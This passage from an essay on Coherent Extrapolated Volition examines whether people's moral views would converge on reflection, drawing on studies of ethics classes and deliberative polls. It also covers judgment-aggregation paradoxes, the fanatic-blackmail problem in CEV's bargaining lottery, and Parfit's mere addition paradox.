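He now thinks this fails, and he explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds what seem to him good grounds for rejecting them, and reaches a reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks, roughly, that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject.

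An ideal reasoner would start from credible premises. But we can't say which of two reasoners does so without already knowing what is desirable, and the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that. In 1994 Smith answered that people who reason from bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what these faults are without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

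Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Just as a good parasite is good at living off its host, a good agent is good at doing what it has reason to do. An ideal agent would succeed reliably, even if circumstances changed. But its success is fragile if its own later desires might undo it or other people might get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents must share two strong desires, one for everyone to be able to learn and get what they want, and one not to interfere with others doing so.

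Smith's argument produces agreement, but mainly through its description of an ideal agent. A well-informed tyrant has an obvious reason to want others not to interfere with him, but it is less obvious why he must want not to interfere with them. Smith replies that the tyrant succeeds only while he stays more powerful than everyone else, so he is not an ideal agent. The tyrant could accept this and still see no reason to change.

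The new argument is also of limited use to someone extrapolating ordinary moral views, because it doesn't start from them. Smith now accepts that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he once thought. If his argument works, it shows what all reflective agents ought to want, which may differ from what the villagers would want after improving their own views.

### Whether present agreement would last

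In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that people are already close to sharing one morality. People can seem close because those with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and because many moral disputes are really about facts. For example, someone may oppose legal euthanasia only because he expects it to harm society.

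Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while disagreeing about what they are for. Suppose one person thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and another thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both favour curing malaria. But with much more powerful technology, the first might aim for a life of uniform bliss with few desires left to satisfy, which the second would consider a poor life.

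People also have reasons to conform, so their views can come to agree without better moral reasoning. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

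Whether they separate depends on whether anything draws them in the same direction. Suppose that two people start with the same view, represented by the number 0, and that each step of reflection moves each of them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. In one version nothing else affects them. In the other, good arguments also take each person a tenth of the way back towards 0 at every step. The typical distance between them (the root mean square) is then:

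| Steps of reflection | No common pull | A common pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3.2 |

The two versions look the same after one step of reflection, so we can't tell which is correct by observing people who have barely begun to reflect. Even when a shared influence draws people's views together, some disagreement remains.

Past moral progress may be weaker evidence of such agreement than it seems, even though many societies have come to reject slavery and accept democracy and the equality of women. People today judge the past by modern values, so history naturally appears to have moved towards them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest other causes. Liberal societies may simply have done better economically, or one large wave of change may have spread from countries that could easily have been different. And groups who suffered from past injustices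 could often protest and organise, unlike the chickens and other animals that farms now slaughter in the tens of billions each year.

These arguments weaken the evidence for convergence, but they don't show that reflection makes people's views diverge. Some of the causes they rely on also work against agreement. If social pressure can make people agree for bad reasons, it can also keep a village in a feud that its members would give up on reflection.

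### Disagreement as a permanent condition

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that people share a single underlying moral goal, such as reducing suffering, which better thinking would reveal. They also reject the view that members of a society disagree only because they misunderstand each other. They think societies work despite conflicts that "cannot be argued away", because courts, customs and habits of compromise keep the peace.

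In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues think that an account of ethics can likewise start from the assumption that disagreement is permanent.

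Leibo and colleagues give examples of both deep and practical differences. Christians traditionally believe that each person has a soul, which Buddhists deny. Some people think a fair division gives everyone the same amount, while others think it should depend on need, effort or rank. They also argue that people cannot easily tell which of their own society's rules are essential and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. Someone who reflects alone on their convictions may therefore keep many that are only local custom.

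As evidence, Leibo and colleagues say that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This counts against quick convergence. But people today get far less education and time to think than Smith or Yudkowsky had in mind, so persistent disagreement is compatible with eventual agreement. Leibo and colleagues describe convergence as something to study empirically, and they accept that better information could resolve some disputes. Their alternative also relies on a common aim, because asking "How can we live together?" is useful only to people who want to live together.

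They also give CEV as an example of the axiom, which is only partly fair. CEV does give improved views more authority than present ones, but it is meant to work even if those improved views only partly agree, and Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find.

One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments shows how hope of convergence can hide disagreement. He imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a mistake with a powerful AI. They ask what advice they would give an atheist in the same position, and decide that he should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They are content with this because they expect everyone to accept Islam after enough thought, while the atheist may be content because he expects the opposite. At least one side is wrong about the result,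 and their agreement on the procedure could end once the result became clear.

### Students, meat and a weekend of discussion

Experiments can at least show the effects of the first steps in improving people's views. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, and the other read an article by Singer on giving to charity. The students could also watch a related video, and then they attended a 50-minute discussion class.

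About a week later, 43 per cent of students assigned to the meat classes agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of students assigned to the charity classes. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, early results showed no sign that meat-eating rose again during two months of monitoring.

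Cokelet and Singer had predicted the change in purchases, but Schwitzgebel, who knew how often ethics professors eat the meat they condemn, had expected no detectable effect. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the three researchers repeated the lesson with 730 students and again found that students ate less meat afterwards.

The first study does not show that good arguments caused the change. All the assigned reading was on one side, although the teachers also presented objections. Every teacher of a meat class was a vegetarian who had volunteered for the topic, and some told their students they were vegetarian. Students may have responded to the arguments, to pictures of factory farms in the optional video, or to a teacher they liked.

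The results also show that persuading people is different from bringing them into agreement. Suppose we pick two students at random and ask whether one of them calls factory-farmed meat unethical while the other does not. In the charity group the chance is

2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.41,

and in the meat group it is

2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49.

The lesson moved students towards vegetarianism and increased the disagreement among them. The figures don't show whether that disagreement would last. Students moving from near-agreement that eating meat is acceptable to near-agreement that it isn't would become more divided along the way, but the figures would look the same if the argument had already convinced everyone it ever would.

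Deliberative polls give people balanced information and more time. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. The participants then answer the same questions again. In October 1999, for example, 347 Australians spent a weekend in Canberra discussing whether their country should become a republic.

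Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings of options before and after polls of this kind in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, but their rankings did fit better into a common order.

The Australian question shows why this matters. The options were to keep the Queen, to have parliament choose a president, or to let the people elect one. Suppose three voters rank them as follows:

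| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Queen | Parliament's choice | Elected president |
| Bruce | Parliament's choice | Elected president | Queen |
| Clare | Elected president | Queen | Parliament's choice |

Two of the three voters prefer the Queen to parliament's choice, two prefer parliament's choice to an elected president, and two prefer an elected president to the Queen. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

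Now suppose the voters see the options as steps away from the present system, with parliament's choice in the middle. Clare still wants an elected president but now ranks parliament's choice above the Queen. Parliament's choice then beats both alternatives by two votes to one, so the majority preferences no longer form a circle, even though nobody has changed their first choice. Rankings are called single-peaked when the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. That share rose after discussion, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learnt more.

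Discussion can help people agree on what their disagreement is about. This is useful for combining their views, but it is much less than Smith hoped for. This benefit also depends on the issue having one main dimension. If Clare cares about the Queen as a symbol and also about ordinary people having a vote, her original ranking may be sensible, and what she learns need not change it.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model write statements meant to express what members of a small group could agree on. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their own views often moved closer together. But a mediator can also win support with wording that each side interprets differently. Argle and Bargle could both endorse "society should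 treat dying people with compassion" and still disagree about euthanasia.

### Asking which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried a method closer to extrapolation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population, how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they thought mattered in such a situation and summarised each person's answer as a value. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

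The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from one value to another that people considered wiser. About 89 per cent of participants thought the graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although nobody had labelled those people experts.

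This is evidence that people on opposite sides can recognise some changes of view as improvements. But the question was how to advise someone, and people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may agree that a good adviser listens first. People can also find a graph fair and still reject the values at the top of it, just as a defeated candidate can think the election was fair. Finally, a language model wrote the summaries and the stories, and its wording may have influenced which changes seemed wise.

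In their later paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues object that a ranking of values shows only that one group puts free speech above protection from harmful speech and another does the opposite. It leaves out the groups' reasons, so a moral argument looks like a difference of taste. The researchers want descriptions that include those reasons and distinguish a change of values someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. But they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

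A lesson or a weekend of discussion is therefore only a limited substitute for idealisation. It can show that some arguments change minds and conduct, and which disagreements disappear once people know the facts, but not what people would believe after fifty more years of thought. A better test of convergence would give the same balanced material to groups with very different starting views and check whether the gap between them narrowed. The researchers could vary the order of the arguments and test the groups again a year later. If farmers and vegetarians moved towards each other in every version, that would be some evidence that reflection leads people towards similar views.

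### Consistent people in an inconsistent group

Suppose that improvement stops short of agreement, and someone has to combine what is left. Taking a vote on each question may seem the fairest method. But three people with perfectly consistent views can produce a contradiction:

| | Farming causes serious suffering | If it does, eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
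| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Bill thinks that animal suffering does not make eating meat wrong, Carol thinks that the animals do not suffer much, and neither has made a mistake in logic. Making each person's views consistent, the second step of an extrapolation, therefore does not prevent the majority's views from being inconsistent.

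Better information might make the majority consistent in this case. If farming does cause serious suffering, an improved Carol would know it and agree with Ann. But no fact would resolve the inconsistency if the first statement were "an animal's pain matters as much as a person's".

List and Philip Pettit showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They considered rules for turning individual yes-or-no judgements into group judgements, and asked for three things:

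- The rule works for every combination of consistent and complete individual views.
- It treats everyone equally, so that if Ann and Bill exchanged all their opinions, the result would be the same.
- It decides each statement by looking only at who accepts that statement, and it uses the same standard for every statement.

They proved that when the statements are logically connected in ways like those in the example, no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent view. So anyone who combines moral judgements has to give something up, and the choice can decide the verdict:

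| What is given up | One possible rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same standard for every statement | Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Eating meat is wrong |
| Equal treatment | Adopt Ann's views | Eating meat is wrong |
| A complete view | Accept only what more than two thirds accept | No view on any of the three |
| Handling every combination of views | Vote only when people's views line up in a suitable way | No vote until somebody changes their mind |

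Voting on the premises respects people's reasons but leads to the conclusion that eating meat is wrong, which Bill and Carol both deny. If the group instead voted only on the conclusion, it would permit eating meat, but it would have no agreed reason for doing so and no guide to similar cases, such as fur farming.

Requiring more than two thirds works because the contradiction involves three statements: the two premises and the denial of the conclusion. If more than two thirds of people accepted each of these, fewer than a third would reject any one of them. Even if no two of those rejections came from the same person, someone would be left who accepted all three, and no consistent person could. In general, if the smallest sets of statements that contradict each other have at most k members, it is enough to accept only statements with support above

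(k − 1)/k.

This becomes very demanding for longer arguments. If a valid argument has 20 premises, and a population splits into 20 equal groups that each reject a different one, then every premise has 95 per cent support, yet nobody may accept the conclusion. The argument involves 21 statements, so the safe level is above 20/21, or about 95.2 per cent. Real disagreements seldom divide so neatly, because people who reject one premise often reject others too. But the example shows that people can nearly agree on every principle without anyone holding the morality that results.

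The rule can also leave obvious gaps. If 75 per cent of people accept each of Ann's premises, as few as half may accept both. The group would then accept each premise but have no view on what follows from the two together. It avoids contradicting itself, but people would find it odd if an individual refused to draw conclusions in this way.

### Acting only where wishes agree

CEV also does not provide a complete view. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are predictable and not muddled, and face no strong disagreement. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly or base their wish on a settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

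Numbers alone therefore do not decide. In his example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Let the weight of a group be its percentage of the population, multiplied by the strength of its wish and by one minus its muddle, with strength and muddle both between 0 and 1:

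| | Percentage | Strength | Muddle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Minority | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 |

The minority outweighs the majority and can probably stop the majority's wish from taking effect. The minority's own wish may still not take effect, because Yudkowsky makes agreement easier to block than to create.

Giving less weight to confused wishes partly answers the incoherence objection, since a machine can still act on the clear ones. But it may shift influence from ordinary people to ideologues. A man with strong feelings and a thoroughly consistent defence of slavery could count for more than someone who dislikes slavery but also thinks property rights are sacred, and has never compared the two views.

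The best reply is that CEV measures muddle after people have learnt more and thought longer. If reflection reduced the majority's muddle from 0.6 to 0.2, the majority's weight would double to 14.4. Ordinary people's influence therefore depends on how well the extrapolation resolves their contradictions, and a poor extrapolation would reduce that influence because of its own failure to resolve them.

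Weighing wishes by their strength is also difficult, because there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's feelings with another's. If a calm woman's wish is scored at 0.3 and an excitable man's at 0.9, whether hers is really weaker depends partly on how the programmers measure strength. Counting every wish equally would avoid this problem, but then a majority with hardly any preference could override people who care a great deal.

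Predicting how many people would agree may be easier than predicting each person's view. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would accept some proposal on reflection, without knowing what any particular person would think. Pollsters similarly forecast elections without knowing how a given voter will vote. But if the machine's model of how people reflect made everyone's views slightly too close to its programmers' views, including all eight billion people would not correct the error.

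### What agreement leaves out

A standard limited to points of agreement could still contain a great deal, and it may be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Almost everyone, under almost any improvement of their views, would presumably oppose killing people at random, torturing children, or covering the solar system with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks people's wishes are most likely to converge where the need is most obvious, and he describes CEV partly as emergency first aid for humanity.

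It does much less to settle the questions people argue about. In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) study this formally, using choices about whom a car should save in an accident. One person would rather save 1 adult and 4 children than 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs, and the other has the opposite preference. George and Ozaki look for a middle ground, which is roughly the strongest consistent set of statements that each follow from somebody's views and contradict no single statement anyone has made.

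They suggest that these two people could agree that saving 1 adult and 4 children is at least as good as saving 2 adults and 3 children. This follows from the first person's view, since taking away the dogs only makes the alternative worse. The second person can accept it if the dogs were what mattered to him. But this agreement doesn't settle what the car should do when there are dogs on the road, which was the case they disagreed about.

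George and Ozaki also prove that a middle ground may not exist, and that when it does there may be several. Two different middle grounds always contradict each other, so people would still have to choose between them. Seeking agreement among many people can therefore raise the same problem as repairing one person's views, because several results can be equally faithful to the original views.

Leaving a question open also favours one side, because existing practice continues. Suppose extrapolated humanity is firmly divided over eating meat, so the AI does nothing about it. Farms then go on slaughtering animals, as one side wants. If Argle and Bargle remain divided over euthanasia, the existing law stays in force, so the same disagreement would leave euthanasia banned in some places and legal in others.

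Yudkowsky feared that requiring wide agreement would also make the programmers' first mistakes hard to correct, so he considered letting a strong enough majority rewrite the procedure completely, without having to compromise with those who disagree. The standard would then settle more questions, but most of humanity could impose its improved views on the rest.

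## Outcomes that the people themselves would reject

Someone may hate an extrapolated outcome because other people's improved views have prevailed over his own. Even when nobody has outvoted him, he may hate an outcome that he would want after more learning and reflection but can't imagine wanting now. Or his firm convictions may conflict in some unfamiliar case, so that every consistent standard goes against one of them. In each situation, his objection might show that the standard is faulty, or only that his present view is.

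### Judging the year 2000 from 1800

In a 1986 essay, Railton held that what is good for a person must be able to engage him, at least if he were rational and well informed. He thought any other account of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated".

How demanding this condition is depends on who must find the result attractive. If only the improved person must, every extrapolation would meet the condition, because its result is by definition what the improved person wants. If the person must find it attractive exactly as he is, nobody could be mistaken about his own good, and the dehydrated Lonnie would be right to drink milk.

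A reasonable version lies in between, and requires that the person can get from his present concerns to the new view through reasons he can appreciate along the way. Lonnie can do this easily, since he wants to feel better and only needs to learn that he is dehydrated. Carlsmith's altruist, whom a novel would turn into an egoist, can't, because nothing he cares about now gives him a reason to change. Yudkowsky accepts something similar. He could imagine handing the world over to a wish that nobody alive understands, but he would want an understandable reason for doing so, since otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cares.

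He is much less worried by outcomes that merely shock people. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Some would be appalled that the federal government had forced every state to treat black people as persons, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

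Yudkowsky concludes that something about a much better future is guaranteed to horrify people alive today. For example, he suggests that humanity might abandon private property, move everyone's mind into a computer whether they like it or not, or make rape legal. The last suggestion shows how little the argument proves. If good and bad futures would both horrify people, their horror doesn't show whether a future is good or bad.

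How much weight to give people's horror at an outcome depends on what the horror is based on. A Virginian who opposed interracial marriage because he thought black people less intelligent was relying on a falsehood, so his objection counts against his own view. But if a man who can't bring himself to return runaway slaves, and wishes he were sterner, saw a future in which he had become so, he might be horrified, and rightly.

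America in 1800 also included almost 900,000 enslaved people, about a sixth of the population. Few of them would have voted against abolition, so a veto by "the past" would have come from the people who held power then.

### Whether "I still disagree" settles the matter

Denying the past a veto seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's rule that if a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision is final. Yudkowsky holds this rule because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He would not believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's real wishes while Fred protested.

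Neither reason applies to a machine that predicts Fred accurately and has no urge to meddle. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that different precautions suit people and machines. For example, he says a genie would not help Fred if it warned him about a dangerous wish but granted it as soon as he told it to stop talking back.

On this account, Fred's refusal matters only as a protection against bad guesses. Many people would add that Fred is entitled to make his own mistakes, however good the prediction. That entitlement applies much more strongly to his own life than to other people's. If Fred refuses an operation, his refusal should usually be final, even if a perfect predictor knows that he will regret it. But his refusal to let his neighbour marry someone of another race should not decide whether they marry. Most of the objections that Yudkowsky imagines people from 1800 making are to how others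 live, so one can ignore them and still respect a friend's refusal about his own life.

But America changed over several generations, through argument, legislation and a civil war, and the people who objected in 1800 died before they had to live in the society of 2000. A machine that worked out in 1800 what Americans would eventually want, and acted on it, would have made those changes at once. This would have been an enormous gain for the enslaved. Where the changes affected how the objectors themselves had to live, it would have been much harsher on them than what happened. Yudkowsky advises humanity to take things slowly once such a machine exists. He also expects people's direct votes to gradually replace the extrapolation, as their decisions come to match what they would want on reflection.

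The rule about friends also assumes that Fred has heard the argument, but under CEV he might never hear it. Yudkowsky suspects that a machine that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of asking what their improved selves think. He adds that nobody is obliged to change their opinions to match the result.

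So a man might wake up in a changed world, go on objecting to it, and never find out why his improved self approved. There may be reasons that would engage him, as Railton requires, but they can't do so unless the machine discloses them. His objection shows that nobody has justified the outcome to him, though not that the outcome is bad. This lack of justification matters more for a rule of action, which changes his life, than for a theory about what "right" means.

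### When the majority is selfish

Learning more will not always reconcile a minority to what the majority wants, even if it might reconcile the Virginian to the year 2000. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would be kind, or care about kindness, once extrapolated. The other 80 per cent would not vote to make themselves miserable, but they might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since the voters themselves would lose nothing by it. They might also deprive the 20 per cent of any further say, or make sure that this minority grew up selfish too.

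Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal. He doubts that most people are that selfish, because the wish to be a better person seems common to all cultures, but admits that his intuition about this is worthless as evidence.

Arbital describes an even harder case, in which 90 per cent of people are selfish at heart and no reasonable extrapolation would change that. They want rights for themselves and permission to create artificial people and hurt them. Under CEV, a few strong wishes can normally counter many weak ones, but here the majority would enjoy this power so much that its wishes outweigh even those of a determined minority.

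This minority's improved selves also object, so nobody can tell them that they would agree if they knew more. Nor can they be asked to give way for the sake of fairness, since the plan is extremely unfair to the artificial people, who have no say because they don't exist when the extrapolation takes place. The minority's objection therefore counts against the outcome in a way that the Virginian's did not.

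This case is a bigger problem for some theories than for others. If "right" meant whatever most people would want after reflection, torturing artificial people would be right here, which is a good reason to reject that definition. Arbital's own theory ties the meaning of "right" to the speaker's extrapolated views, so a member of the minority who calls the torture wrong and a member of the majority who calls it permissible are both saying something true. Someone who supports CEV only as a fair way to share power can say that a fair procedure has produced a terrible result, as a fair trial sometimes does.

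A libertarian correspondent told Yudkowsky that this possibility made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that the correspondent believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, while CEV puts such rights to a vote. But a machine can learn about these rights only from people who believe in them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the correspondent would want a small group's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. The correspondent answered that he wanted such a group to have power only over themselves. This is a good answer because a right not to be tortured protects its holder without giving him control over anyone else's life. Yudkowsky responded that this amounts to a different procedure, in which each person's wishes govern only that person.

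### A threat from one person in a hundred

The version of CEV on Arbital tries to protect minorities through Bostrom's imaginary parliament, in which a delegate for each extrapolated person bargains over what to do. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote, with an option that has 1 per cent of the votes having a 1 per cent chance of winning. The lottery is never held, but large groups have a reason to make concessions to small ones because they must bargain as if they could lose. In Arbital's example, a small group of vegans can win protection for animals by using most of their influence on that issue, since hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals.

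In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg showed that this rule also gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They would accept a large chance of a lesser punishment instead of a small chance of the worst one. The heretics' delegates must treat that small chance as real, so their best option is to agree.

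Yudkowsky has since suggested figures that make the problem easy to calculate. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are fanatics. Their favourite outcome is worth −100 to everyone else, the best outcome is worth +1, and having nothing at all is worth 0. If the other 99 per cent all want the best outcome, the imagined lottery is worth this much to each of them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

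This is worse than nothing, so the 99 per cent would do better to give the fanatics everything of value, in return for a promise not to hurt anyone, than to face the lottery.

More generally, if the fanatics' share of the population is p and their favourite outcome is worth −h to everyone else, the lottery is worth

(1 − p) − ph,

which is negative whenever h is greater than (1 − p)/p. A commenter on Cederborg's post points out that the problem also arises on a small scale, for example among five people sharing a cake, if one of them is a sadist. By the same formula, the sadist can take the whole cake if the harm he wants to do is more than four times as bad as the cake is good. In a large population the harm has to be greater, but the others may then accept something far worse than nothing:

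| Fanatics | Value of their favourite outcome to others | Value of the lottery to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −10,000 | −99.01 |
| 0.01% | −10,000 | −0.0001 |
| 0.01% | −1,000,000 | −99.0001 |

A very powerful machine could presumably keep inventing worse punishments, so even the smallest group of fanatics can be dangerous. In one of Cederborg's examples, the lesser punishment is that the machine creates 10¹⁵ minds for every heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The delegates would accept even this if the alternative were bad enough.

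Refusing to give in to blackmail wouldn't help, because the fanatics really do want everyone else to suffer. Abolishing the imagined lottery would remove their power, but Cederborg warns that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. The lottery protects the vegans and empowers the fanatics in the same way, by giving every small group a chance of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

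In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's article agreeing that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. He said that anyone who could not reliably notice the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out CEV. He added that people of present human intelligence probably should not attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

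This concession concerns one bargaining rule, which his 2004 essay did not use. The essay required strong agreement, so 1 per cent of the population would have little chance of getting everyone else punished. But the bargaining rule was meant to be fair to minorities, and it had been part of the published proposal since 2016.

Cederborg thinks the problem arises with any machine that does what a group wants. In a group of billions, no individual has a meaningful influence on which wishes about her the machine adopts. He suggests ignoring a wish about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. A wish that a heretic suffer in hell would then carry no weight, so the fanatics would have nothing to bargain with.

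This rule depends on deciding which wishes are "about" a person and which show concern for her. An inquisitor might say that he tortures heretics to save their souls. Common sense rejects this, but it is less clear about parents who want to stop their daughter from marrying a man they think will make her unhappy. The rule could also discard the wish to lock up a murderer, who would not approve and would not benefit, unless that wish counts as one about his future victims. The rule protects only people in the extrapolation base, so it does not protect the artificial people whom a selfish majority wants to own.

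### Three worlds that nobody can rank comfortably

In population ethics, which studies choices that affect who will exist, a person can object to every possible answer even when everyone shares her views. The best-known example is the mere addition paradox, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares three worlds that differ in population and quality of life. On the scale used here, a life at 0 falls just short of being worth living.

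| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 10 | 110 million | 55 |
| B | 2 million at 60 | 120 million | 60 |

Suppose that the two groups in A+ live on separate islands and know nothing of each other. Many people find all three of these judgements convincing:

- A+ is at least as good as A. The extra people have lives worth living, and nobody else is worse off.
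- B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, more welfare in total, and no inequality.
- A is better than B. Everyone in A has an excellent life, and nobody in B does.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B must be better than A, which contradicts the last judgement. As with the judgements about the trolley, a person can become consistent by giving up any one of them:

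| She denies that | Her ranking | What she has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A+ is at least as good as A | A, then B, then A+ | Adding a million lives worth living, at no cost to anyone, makes the world worse |
| B is better than A+ | A+ at least as good as A, then B | It is no improvement to raise a million people from 10 to 60 by lowering a million from 100 to 60 |
| A is better than B | B, then A+ at least as good as A | Lower welfare for everyone can be better if there are more people |

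She could keep all three judgements (B is better than A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is better than B) by denying that "better" is transitive in the way "taller" is. But the judgements would still form a circle, like the one with the pizza toppings, so she would have no ranking of the three worlds.

Giving up the last judgement may look like the smallest sacrifice until she repeats the argument. In each round, the population doubles when people with a tenth of the current welfare arrive, and then everyone moves to 60 per cent of the original level. After k rounds there are

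2ᵏ million people at a welfare of 100 × 0.6ᵏ.

After ten rounds, 1,024 million people each have a welfare of about 0.6, and total welfare has risen from 100 million to about 619 million. If every round is an improvement, a population of a billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a population of a million people with excellent lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

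Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2017) describe a series of proofs that every way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unwelcome implication, such as a circular ranking or a preference for adding people who suffer over adding people whose lives are good.

Ranking worlds by average welfare has the second of these defects. It puts A first, as many people want. But adding one miserable person at −10 to A lowers the average only from 100 to about 99.9999, while adding a million people at 10 lowers it to 55. On this view, creating the one miserable person is better than creating the million whose lives are worth living. Greaves and Ord think any honest inquirer should be uncertain which view is correct.

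Better information can't remove this conflict, because the example already specifies everything that matters. Someone who firmly believes all three judgements about the three worlds can truthfully complain that any consistent standard contradicts at least one of them. That complaint can't be enough to refute a standard, because it would refute every consistent one. But she may reasonably prefer a standard that gives up the judgement she is least sure of.

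### What people think about adding people

Not everyone accepts all three judgements. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on what people without philosophical training think about such questions. On the whole, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare.

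These two preferences conflict in Parfit's example. Total welfare favours B, then A+, then A, while average welfare favours A, then B, then A+.

An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, found less support for adding people. Only 35 per cent of participants thought a larger population with good lives was better than a smaller one with equally good lives, though 69 per cent thought a smaller population was better when the lives were bad. Worries about overpopulation probably affected the answers. Fewer people may therefore face the full paradox than philosophers suppose, but those who avoid it already reject one of the judgements behind it.

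Participants also gave suffering more weight than happiness in some cases. In the first experiment, Caviola and colleagues divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as someone falling in love and the rest as unhappy as someone being tortured. On average, they thought about 76 per cent of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The other group imagined a world where everyone alternates between the same two extremes, and thought people would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time.

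Perhaps torture simply seemed more intense than falling in love. The next experiment, with 356 people, therefore used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. A "very mild" feeling was at −1 or +1. The last column of this table shows what share of happy people would make happiness and suffering balance exactly, if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100:

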